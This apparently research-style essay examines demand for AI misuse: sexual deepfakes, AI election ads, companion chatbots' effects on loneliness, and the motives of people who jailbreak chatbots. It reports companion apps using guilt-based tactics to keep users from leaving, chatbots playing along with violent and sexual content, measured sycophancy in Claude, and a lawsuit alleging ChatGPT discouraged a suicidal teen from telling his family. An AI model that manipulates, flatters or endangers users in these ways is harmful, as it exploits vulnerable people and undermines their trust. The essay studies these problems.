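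The figure of 24 is probably lower than the number of requests that led to sexual deepfakes, possibly by a lot, but the data can't show by how much. The researchers used a language model to find real people among the requests that Civitai had rated as adult. The model would not process explicit pictures, so they gave it only the titles and descriptions, and it would have missed a request that identified its target only in a picture. Requesters also had reason to be vague, since Civitai allowed only "work-safe" images of real people and in August 2024 prohibited requests for them altogether. And a buyer can use a model of an actress's face for sexual images whatever the request said.

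Most of the demand for sexual material on the site was for depictions of people who don't exist, so a filter that blocked only real people would not stop most of these requests.

The busiest fifth of requesters posted 56% of the requests for real people and 49% of the adult requests. Banning them would have left 44% of the requests for real people in place. Both kinds of request were much less concentrated than the extremist viewing that Chen and colleagues found on YouTube.

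Requesters offered little money, on average $6.00 for adult requests and $5.30 for others. Recorded payments totaled about $27,000, though some buyers paid extra in ways the researchers couldn't track. Prices may have been low because the work was easy rather than because buyers cared little, since requesters awarded the payment in 84% of cases. The market was also tiny for a site with 12 to 13 million monthly visitors. Most people who wanted something similar probably found it free or made it themselves.

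Some users knew that others would object. When people questioned the ethics of one request, the requester replied that the woman in the example pictures was his wife, which nobody could check.

### From asking to making

On forums where nobody pays, most requests for sexual deepfakes fail. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments from June to November 2025 in a long-running discussion of sexual deepfakes on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The researchers labelled a sample by hand, and software then labelled most of the comments. Users asked others to make an image 17,702 times and got a response 62 times, or 0.4%. The software tended to miss labels, but even if it had missed nine out of ten responses, fewer than 4% of requests would have succeeded.

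Many people therefore tried to get a sexual deepfake from the forum and failed. Lack of skill was presumably one obstacle, since most of those who asked for tools or advice wanted to make images themselves.

Some users did learn to make images themselves, though Medeiros and colleagues could track only the few who posted under a name. Of 172 named users who posted images they had made, 71 had first appeared in another role. Nearly all of the 71 had started by joining the conversation rather than by asking for images, and 40 had been in contact with someone who taught others before they posted their own work. The teaching may have led them to make images, or they may have sought out teachers because they were already determined to make them. Either way, a forum can help more people make these images without anyone releasing a better model.

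The people on such a forum are not typical of everyone who makes sexual deepfakes. Requests there concerned celebrities far more often than private individuals. Le and Döring's *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2026) examined 134 accounts of specific cases posted on Reddit, in which the makers often targeted people they knew. At least 81% of the perpetrators were men and 86% of the victims were women. Five of the accounts dated from 2022, 24 from 2023 and 85 from 2024. Easier tools could explain this rise, but growing awareness of the problem could also have led more people to write about it. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports that pupils at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries made sexual images of classmates, with at least 600 victims.

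The makers' motives also vary. For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 people who used AI to make sexual content. Three said they had made images of real people without consent, citing sexual gratification, boredom, status in a community and money. The researchers recruited from communities that forbade such images, so three in 28 is not an estimate of how common the abuse is. Other participants made sexual content to explore their own sexuality, express themselves creatively or learn technical skills. The interviews show that people can have a strong interest in AI-made sexual content without wanting to depict a real person.

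### Grok in January 2026

Making deepfakes became easier at the end of December 2025, when the social network X began letting users edit any picture posted there by asking Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. Many users asked it to undress women, often in public replies to the women's own posts.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate is not a count of sexual deepfakes, because it includes images of people in swimwear or underwear and the group did not check which images were made from photographs of real people. Even a small fraction of the 3 million would far exceed the 323 requests on Civitai.

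X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January. Five days later, it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations.

The surge began within days of the change, which suggests that many people already wanted to make sexual deepfakes and that a lack of access had held them back. Forum users were already interested in Grok, which accounted for 13% of the references to particular models in Medeiros and colleagues' data up to November 2025. But X probably also created some of the demand. Grok posted its pictures publicly, so people who had never thought of digitally undressing a stranger saw others do it, apparently without consequences. Some may have joined in for the audience, which a private app would not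 have given them.

The law covers only some of the people involved in sexual deepfakes. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish them, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Medeiros and colleagues note that US law covers those who post the images and the platforms that host them, but not those who supply the tools or teach others to use them. British law also covers those who make the images, but not most of those who supply the tools. It is less clear how such laws apply when a platform's own chatbot makes and posts the image.

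### Elections from 2024 to 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan concluded in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) that AI had added little to deception in that year's elections, which many people had expected deepfakes to disrupt. They argued that this was because deception was already cheap, and that demand for misinformation was the real constraint. They examined 78 cases from around the world, collected by the magazine *Wired*. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI, for example by hiring an actor or an editor, would have cost a few hundred dollars at most.

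The sample includes only cases that journalists noticed, so it could be missing successful hoaxes. It is still reasonable evidence about uplift, meaning how much AI adds to what people could already do. Before generative AI, a propagandist with a small budget could buy a fake, but a teenager who wanted a sexual image of a classmate usually lacked both the money and the courage to hire someone.

*A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (2026) reports that people published more political deepfakes shortly before major events in the 2024 US campaign, and that users liked and commented on them more at those times. This suggests that makers of political deepfakes want an advantage at particular moments, while demand for sexual images continues all year.

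Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin clearly meant to deceive showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won by a landslide. In December, after US voting had again passed without a disaster, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, warned against complacency. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) quotes the group's analyst Isabel Linzer as saying that politicians were "getting more comfortable" with the technology.

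She was right about the politicians. By May 2026, researchers who track campaign advertising had identified 33 political ads made or altered with AI in the US midterm campaign, on which about $20 million had been spent. By early September, there were at least 164 such ads and spending had reached nearly $80 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the final total was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 campaign, which implies that campaigns spent no more than about $62,000 on such ads in 2024.

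The totals measure what campaigns paid to show the ads, not what the ads cost to make. They amount to less than 2% of all campaign ad spending, which Dale Leal puts at more than $10 billion in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026). The Wesleyan researchers found ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, so they will have missed the less obvious ones. Closer attention may also explain some of the growth, but it could not plausibly account for a 3,000-fold rise.

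Campaigns used AI "almost exclusively" for attacks, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). They often targeted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. One ad showed him rewriting the Book of Genesis and finishing in crayon, and included a notice that AI had generated some of it. Another showed him singing in a dress. Both made him look ridiculous, which hardly depended on viewers believing the scenes were real. A third ad, described in Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), was more deceptive. It showed a realistic Talarico speaking to the camera in front of a Texas flag, in a video he never filmed. As of early September, 69% of the AI ads that the Wesleyan researchers had found had no AI disclaimer.

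Both parties could buy the same software, but Deck reports that groups affiliated with the Republicans were behind 90% of the ads. Since capability was the same and access was similar, the difference presumably reflects what each party's campaigns wanted to do or were willing to be seen doing. This is perhaps the clearest evidence in the comparison that demand matters, although the 90% figure may be too high if the researchers found it easier to spot the broad comedy that some Republican groups favoured.

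The ads do not seem to have won many votes. Talarico won his race, and Javaid (2026) reports heavy Republican losses elsewhere in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. But an election result is a poor test of the ads, because Talarico might have won by more without them, and some Republicans had said before the vote that his opponent, Ken Paxton, was a bad choice. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning to use AI and had a lot left to try.

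Weak safeguards would not have stopped anyone who wanted to make an ordinary political fake. In tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, chatbots argued against election conspiracy theories but still produced fake election images (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Most of them also failed to recognise AI-made images, including their own. Ahmed also reports that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Some outlets published them before OpenAI stopped the operation.

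### Persuasion without fakery

Propagandists may not need fakes to change minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in the UK talk to AI models about political issues. Extra training made a model up to 51% more persuasive and better instructions up to 27%, while tailoring the argument to the individual made less difference. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The small effect of tailoring supports Simon, Altay and Mercier's doubts about personalised persuasion, but the gains from training weaken any doubts based on the limits of 2023 models.

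Getting people to listen is harder. The researchers paid participants to hold these conversations, but few voters will volunteer for a long argument with a campaign's software.

Suppose a company instead had its popular chatbot argue secretly for one side whenever a user brought up economic policy. Even a very persuasive chatbot would have no effect on users who never raised the subject, and perhaps little on those who raised it only in passing. This case therefore weakens Simon, Altay and Mercier's point about audiences less than their point about the models, because a more persuasive message still needs people who are willing to listen. But even a small effect could matter in a close election if the chatbot argued the same way with tens of millions of people.

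### How much of the contrast remains

A sexual deepfake can humiliate its subject even if everyone knows it is fake. Le and Döring list shame, depression and thoughts of suicide among the effects on victims of image-based sexual abuse. A political deepfake meant to deceive succeeds only if it reaches people, convinces them and changes what they do.

The amount of harm that sexual and political deepfakes do is poor evidence of the demand for each. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 people each make a sexual deepfake and another 1,000 each make a political hoax. If half of the sexual deepfakes reach the victim or someone who knows her, 500 do harm. If one hoax in ten spreads widely, one in five of those convinces many viewers, and one in ten of those affects how people vote, two do harm. The sexual deepfakes do harm 250 times as often, although demand for the two is equal. To compare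 demand, it is better to count how many people try to make each kind.

The distinction is not absolute, since the ad with Talarico in a dress was also meant to humiliate him and could damage him without fooling anybody. Political fakes can also do harm by making people distrust genuine recordings, a worry that Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. Nobody has a good measure of that harm, so a comparison based on known victims will omit it.

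The counting method can also change which kind of deepfake appears more common. Political manipulation was the second most common harm in Li and colleagues' incident records, because journalists report deepfakes of candidates but rarely hear about those of classmates. Download counts from a hobbyist site have the opposite bias. Some deepfakes are both sexual and political. In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, found more than 35,000 mentions on deepfake websites of sexual deepfakes of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women.

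Sexual deepfakes are more common than political ones even though the law is stricter about them, so legal risk can't explain the difference. NOTUS's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere, and Many Campaigns Aren't Prepared* noted in December 2025 that Congress had acted against sexual deepfakes but not against political ones. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reported that at least 29 states restrict AI in campaign ads, which leaves up to 21 without such restrictions. The stricter laws may be a response to how common sexual deepfakes had become, and anonymous makers may not fear them.

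Sexual deepfakes are also harder to make than political ones. Mainstream chatbots usually refuse to make sexual images of real people, while the Brennan Center found that several would make election fakes. People who wanted sexual images had to find specialised apps, train add-on models or learn from strangers on a forum, and very many of them did. When Grok briefly allowed such images, their number rose sharply. The most likely reason sexual deepfakes are so widespread, despite worse access and stricter laws, is that far more people want them.

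So demand probably explains most of the difference in how many people make sexual and political deepfakes, but less of the difference in harm. It is a poorer guide to change over time. Flux and Grok each increased deepfake production within weeks, and neither increase required new demand. Judging the demand for AI attack ads by the $62,000 or less that US campaigns spent in 2024 would have led to a badly wrong forecast for 2026.

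## Do companion chatbots meet a need or create one?

Companion chatbots mostly cater to a want that existed before them, since lonely people are more likely to start using them. It is less clear that they satisfy that want. A chat can ease loneliness for a while, but in one large trial, people who had a personal conversation with an AI every day for four weeks ended up lonelier than people who carried on as usual. A minority of users also come to want the chatbot more than they would like to.

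### How many people use them

Companionship is a small part of what people do with general-purpose chatbots. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role-play, according to a United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of conversations as "affective", a category that includes relationship advice, counselling and romantic role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

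Users send more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so 1.9% is over 47 million a day. The percentage also doesn't show how many people are involved. Suppose 100 people each send a chatbot 50 messages a week, and 20 of them each use five of those messages to write about their loneliness. Then 20% of the people have written about loneliness, though only 2% of the messages are about it.

Surveys count people, so they give much higher figures. The French research centre CRÉDOC (2026) found in January that 23% of people under 40 had used AI as a source of psychological support, a friend or a lover. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which estimated that 72% of teenagers in the United States had used an AI companion at least once by the spring of 2025. About a third of the teenagers had used one for social interaction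 or relationships.

The companies' figures also leave out dedicated companion apps. Character.AI, where users design characters for one another to talk to, had more than 20 million active users when Kieserman and colleagues studied it.

It is hard to tell whether the share is growing, because the earlier usage study used different categories from the later one. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people asked for personal guidance in about 6% of conversations, mostly about health, careers or money. Relationships accounted for 12% of these guidance conversations, or roughly 0.7% of all conversations.

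### What users are looking for

In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) used three language models to classify 5,504 posts from Reddit communities devoted to companion apps. Only 45% of the posts were about the poster's own relationship with a bot, even though Fabes had searched for phrases such as "soulmate" and "my Replika". Many of the others were about bugs, subscriptions and company policy. Among the 970 posts mainly about the poster's own relationship, about 47% concerned companionship or emotional support, 46% romance and 8% sex. Posters who wrote about their own bots expressed purely positive feelings nearly twice as often as purely negative ones.

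People choose what to tell strangers, so these posts are a partial record. Some communities forbid explicit material. Fabes also gave each post a single topic, so a post about companionship that also described sexual role-play would count only as companionship. Someone who is unhappy in an AI romance, or bored with it, may never post.

Kieserman and colleagues looked at what people build and use as well as what they post. They collected descriptions of 5.8 million Character.AI characters and examined 1,468 of the most popular and 1,000 chosen at random.

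| What the description sets up | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Obsessive or possessive attachment | 18% | 9% |

Typical examples include a possessive mafia boss and a chief executive whose assistant is the user. Violent characters were nearly twice as common among popular characters, which suggests that people seek them out, although what Character.AI promotes also affects popularity. Kieserman and colleagues compare these scenarios to romantic fiction and conclude that many users want a scene or a story more than a lasting partner. Their evidence comes from descriptions rather than conversations, so it shows what creators intended but not what the characters went on to write.

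Other users want help with their lives. Some said on Reddit that they rehearsed situations that had previously triggered mental health episodes, or talked to parent-like characters to feel better. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) mapped which Reddit communities shared members with companion forums. About 41% of these links led to mental health communities and 25% to communities about human relationships. Chu and colleagues infer that the typical member is a young man who copes with distress by avoiding it, but this is a guess based on the other communities members use. The boyfriend and male boss characters that dominate Character.AI hint at a rather different audience there.

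### Lonely users

Lonely people may choose companion chatbots, the chatbots may make people lonelier, or both may happen. In each case heavy users would tend to be lonelier than other people, so a survey taken at one point in time cannot show which explanation is right.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users for *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, and 244 of them donated chats containing more than 400,000 messages. Stanford University (2026) reported that among people with few friends offline, intense use was associated with lower well-being, especially when companionship was their main reason for using the chatbots. People who were more willing to share sensitive information with a chatbot also tended to be worse off, whereas people who confide in another person usually feel better. But some intense users were doing well, particularly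 those who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful.

The pattern could arise without any harm from the chatbot, because people with few friends and many troubles have more to confide and fewer people to tell. In another survey, of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but that neuroticism, social network size and problematic use, among other factors, did. Problematic use may itself result from talking to chatbots, so the finding does not rule out that they contribute to loneliness.

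### Experiments lasting minutes or weeks

Experiments can separate cause from effect by randomly assigning people to talk to a chatbot. The shortest experiments show the best results for chatbots. In studies described by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, people felt significantly less lonely after 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, about as much as after talking to a person. A chatbot instructed to be helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and one instructed to be useless had none. The relief recurred when people had such a conversation every day for a week. One researcher who has run studies of this kind wrote in To Vima that people who use the apps to relieve loneliness "in large part, get the results that they want".

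UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a less encouraging two-week experiment. Each day, 296 first-semester students either texted another student they didn't know, chatted with a chatbot designed to be an ideal friend, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with 2% for the chatbot group, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). Yet students were in a better mood after chatting with the chatbot than after journaling, and the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners. The researchers suspect that students gained from looking after someone else, which a chatbot doesn't need.

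These results conflict less than they seem to. Someone can feel less alone right after a warm conversation and still say two weeks later that they lack companionship. The students were also surrounded by possible friends, and the researchers think a chatbot might do more for isolated elderly people. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a three-week trial with 183 participants, found no overall effect on social health.

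*Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* covers a four-week trial with 981 people that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran in 2025, alongside an analysis of about 3 million voice conversations. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or by one of two kinds of voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Those who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on it more.

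Neither result settles whether companion chatbots meet a need or create one. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the average fall in loneliness might have happened without it. Participants also chose how long to talk, so those who were already lonelier may have talked more.

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of the participants in a French trial to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The group asked to chat rated the conversations as pleasant, but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family.

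This is the best evidence that AI conversations can cause loneliness, and a user's enjoyment would not have predicted it. It may not apply to everyone who uses a companion app, since most participants had not chosen what they were doing. The comparison group also had no daily task. Focusing on personal problems every day might lower anyone's spirits, with or without an AI, and Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong rumination. A group that wrote about the same problems in a diary would have tested whether the AI made a difference.

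### Following people for a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* that 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four surveys, and that between 26% and 30% were using chatbots socially at any one time. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and after their use rose, they tended to feel even more isolated.

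The evidence that chatbot use predicts later isolation, the second half of that loop, is weaker than the evidence for the first. Folk and Dunn found this effect when they measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected again went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not predict feeling less connected later. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

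Even if both effects are real, they need not produce a spiral. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one extra point of loneliness leads someone to spend half an hour more a week with a chatbot, and that each extra hour adds 0.2 points of loneliness. The original point then comes back as 0.1 points, which come back as 0.01, and so on:

total rise in loneliness = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 1.11 points

The chatbot makes this person about 11% lonelier than the setback alone would have. Loneliness would grow without limit only if the product of the two effects were 1 or more. Average social use of chatbots did not change significantly over the year in Folk and Dunn's study, which suggests that most people are well below that point, though a few could be above it.

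Two studies of dedicated companion apps point towards harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with people. The researchers adjusted for the many who dropped out, but the adjustment depends on assumptions about why they left. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study by researchers in Finland that compared Replika users' Reddit posts with those of similar people, matched on their earlier posts. The Replika users' posts came to show more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. However, several of the 18 users the team interviewed had turned to a companion during grief or after a breakup, and matching on earlier posts can't remove the effect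 of a breakup just before someone downloaded the app.

### Does using a companion make people want one?

A chatbot could create demand for itself by making people lonelier, by forming a habit, or by accustoming them to a listener that never gets tired. People given a chatbot in an experiment generally don't have trouble giving it up, though they should if this happened to most users. After the two-week experiment at the University of British Columbia, students who had texted a person were more likely to carry on than those who had used the chatbot. In an older experiment with seven short conversations over three weeks, people liked the chatbot less and confided in it less over time. Of the 439 Character.AI users who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether.

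Some users want to stop using companion chatbots and have trouble doing so. Kieserman and colleagues analysed 830 Reddit posts about what users called addiction to Character.AI. Several posters shared screenshots showing more than 19 hours of use in a day, and others had skipped classes. One had averaged almost seven hours a day, "thinking it was a magic cure", and felt lonelier as a result. A few posters were grateful for the habit, and one said it had drawn them away from more harmful addictions.

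Demand can also develop during a conversation. Anthropic noticed that long counselling or coaching chats occasionally turned into companionship that the user had not sought, according to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025). Someone who first asks for advice about a work problem might later return for companionship. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, argue that this follows from design, because developers give chatbots personalities and train them on answers that people find warm. Their review explains how even people who wanted only a tool could come to rely on a chatbot, but it does not measure how often this happens.

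Loneliness tends to come before use, which is good evidence that companion chatbots meet an existing need. There is also some evidence that they create demand among heavy users.

### Who starts harmful exchanges

Companion chatbots produce a lot of abusive, violent and sexual writing, which user demand would explain if users ask for it. Chu and colleagues tested whether they do, using more than 30,000 conversations that users had posted to Reddit as screenshots in 2022 and 2023. They used OpenAI's moderation software to score each message from 0 to 1 for four kinds of content, then looked for the first message in each conversation, from either the user or the chatbot, that scored above 0.5. About 27% of the conversations contained such a message.

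| Kind of content | First message: user | First message: chatbot | Second message: user | Second message: chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 674 | 383 | 295 | 458 |
| Violence | 662 | 623 | 395 | 597 |
| Harassment | 827 | 679 | 529 | 780 |
| Self-harm | 48 | 14 | 61 | 27 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that users "overwhelmingly initiate" harmful dialogue, but their counts support a weaker claim. Users lead in every category in the first message, though only narrowly for violence. From the second message onwards, chatbots lead in every category except self-harm, where the numbers are small. Many of the chatbots' second messages were presumably replies to what a user had just written, but the counts don't show how many.

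Chatbots played along with 60% to 70% of users' sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones, and refused or deflected fewer than 10%. These percentages are approximate because another language model classified the replies, and it agreed with human judges on only 61% of a sample.

Screenshots rarely show how a conversation began, because the typical one contained five messages and the user chose where to crop it. People also post the strangest exchanges, and other members reward them with jokes, which gives users a reason to provoke the bot. The software also doesn't distinguish cruelty from consensual fiction. For example, one of the violent messages in the study was a user's announcement that they had murdered the chatbot's entire family.

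On Character.AI, a third person may be involved, because a conversation usually opens with a greeting that the character's creator wrote. If that greeting is violent, the chatbot appears to have started the violence, but one user wrote it and another picked the character, perhaps because of it. Some content is still plainly unwanted. Kieserman and colleagues found users who were upset when family role-play turned flirtatious, and one who posted a warning about a chatbot's description of sexual coercion. Complaints that the chatbots were not sexual enough were far more common.

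In a milder example of users drawing out bad answers, Anthropic's 2026 study found that Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. When people pushed back, the rate was 18%, twice the rate when they didn't. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented conversations of this kind, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic can't be sure the new training was responsible, because other things also changed. But the test gave both models conversations from real users, so the improvement didn't depend on users asking for something different.

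### Apps that resist a goodbye

Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). More than a third of the apps' replies used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People normally send almost nothing after saying goodbye, so the increase is less dramatic than it sounds.

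People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Some wrote back to object, and those replies would inflate any measure of demand based on messages sent. The same tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that judged its chatbot's farewells by the next few minutes of activity could be driving customers away.

De Freitas and colleagues measured what the app did when users clearly said they wanted to leave, while Chu and colleagues mostly measured who first used a certain kind of language. Users can set the tone of a conversation and still have little say over what the product does when they try to end it.

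### Suicidal users and the lawsuits

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people. An equal share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small errors in its software could change the estimates a lot.

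These figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Among hundreds of millions of people, many will be considering suicide in any week, and some will mention it to whatever they happen to be using. A chatbot may even help. Chu and colleagues cite a survey in which 3% of Replika users credited it with easing their suicidal thoughts. But they also found that when one user wrote of having nothing and planning to die that night, the chatbot replied "Goodbye".

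Several families have sued over deaths they blame on chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that he had become dependent on a Character.AI chatbot that held sexual conversations with him and urged him to "come home" shortly before he died. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

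Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They said in their complaint that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. They alleged that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his family about his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. More families sued OpenAI that November.

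Legal complaints give one side's account, and individual cases can show how a chatbot might contribute to suicide but not how often this happens. If the Raines' account is right, their son started using the product for homework, then it became his confidant and later a danger to him. No survey of what new users wanted would then have identified him.

### Wanting company without wanting the harm

People download companion apps for comfort, romance or a good story, and any loneliness or dependence is a side effect. The demand view explains why so many people are exposed to these side effects, but it explains much less about how many of them are harmed.

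Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10 million people use an app for company and that it harms 1% of them, or 100,000 people. If the company stops its characters from pleading with users to stay, and the share falls to 0.5%, the app harms 50,000 people, even though the same 10 million people want the same thing as before. A person's circumstances matter too, since the same hours of use seem to go with more distress in people who have few friends.

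Companion chatbots differ from sexual deepfakes, where the maker wants the very image that injures the victim. A developer who studied only what people request from companion chatbots would find many requests for mafia boss characters, most of them probably harmless, and almost none for dependence.

Self-harm is the exception, because a user in crisis may ask for something that would directly injure them. Even then, the request may not reflect a settled want, since suicidal people are often ambivalent and what they want can change within hours. A refusal that gives them time may therefore serve their own wishes, and a reply that encourages them may strengthen a want that would otherwise have passed.

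## What people who jailbreak chatbots want

Most people who jailbreak chatbots seem to want amusement, sexual material or a particular answer, and few show signs of wanting help with a serious crime. Jailbreaking is useful evidence of demand because people who persist after a refusal want something enough to make an effort. But most of the evidence comes from people who are open about what they do, so it would probably miss someone planning a murder.

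### How common it is

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) provides the best estimate of how many people jailbreak chatbots. In June and July 2024, the researchers screened 3,270 UK adults, a sample that matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. After removing people who rushed or failed a quality check, the researchers analysed the answers of 906 weekly users.

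Among the weekly users, 351 said a chatbot had ever deliberately refused a request, and 231 of them said they had tried to make it produce what it had refused. That is about a quarter of the weekly users and two-thirds of those who had been refused. If the sample is representative, about 9% of all UK adults had tried it.

People who had tried to jailbreak chatbots gave three reasons about equally often: exploring the chatbot's abilities or limits (129 people), having fun (121) and getting particular information (120). Many gave more than one reason. One person added that they were writing a book with a gory scene, and another that the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request. About 32% of the men and 16% of the women had tried jailbreaking, but a statistical model that included gender, age and experience with chatbots could not predict who had.

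The definition is very broad. It covers both someone who politely rephrased a question about medicine after a refusal and someone who spent a whole evening trying to defeat a filter. Grosse and Ebert did not ask what people had requested or whether they got it, so "desired information" could mean a film plot or a recipe for poison. They suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of this behaviour better than "jailbreaking". Presumably far fewer than a quarter of people use the elaborate methods that security researchers study.

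### Playing at crime

Interviews show the motives in more detail. For *Summon a demon and bind it* (2025), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. They approached the people who posted most about breaking chatbots, then asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included researchers, software engineers, an artist and someone who managed stock at a cannabis farm.

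Most of the jailbreakers did it for fun, usually in their own time. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Many were curious about what the models could do, and many worried about the harm they might cause and wanted to expose the models' weaknesses. Some worked in the field or hoped to get a job in it. Others enjoyed the attention, including one whose post of a rap song rewritten in the style of Chaucer reached about 100,000 people.

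Some of their requests would look alarming in a developer's records. People tried to get recipes for methamphetamine, ideas for crimes and ways to evade tax, but also instructions for raising the dead and for turning the world into paper clips. These were games, and one participant set them as challenges for friends and family. The players wanted to see the chatbot give in, and presumably had no use for what they asked for.

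A person playing such a game will tend to choose whatever the developer most wants to prevent, so anyone who measures demand by refused requests will overestimate how many people want to make drugs or bombs. Records from schools have the same problem. *MinorBench* (2025), a study of chatbot safety for children, examined more than 26,000 messages that pupils had sent to teaching chatbots. Many concerned sex, and some asked about stabbing other pupils, pickpocketing a teacher or building a bomb. Most of these pupils were probably showing off, but it is impossible to tell which ones from the messages alone.

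Inie and colleagues define the activity they studied as non-malicious and acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. Their finding that nobody they interviewed wanted to do harm therefore partly reflects whom they chose to study.

### What people request when nobody asks them why

Public collections of chats record what people typed, so they avoid the problem of unreliable answers. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, analysed 573,453 English conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had free access to OpenAI's models through a research site, without an account, in return for letting researchers publish their chats. About 34% of the conversations involved a request for fiction, and 10% were sexually explicit. In a sample checked by hand, the sorting software missed about three in ten explicit conversations and wrongly labelled some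 others as explicit, so the true explicit share may be nearer 12%.

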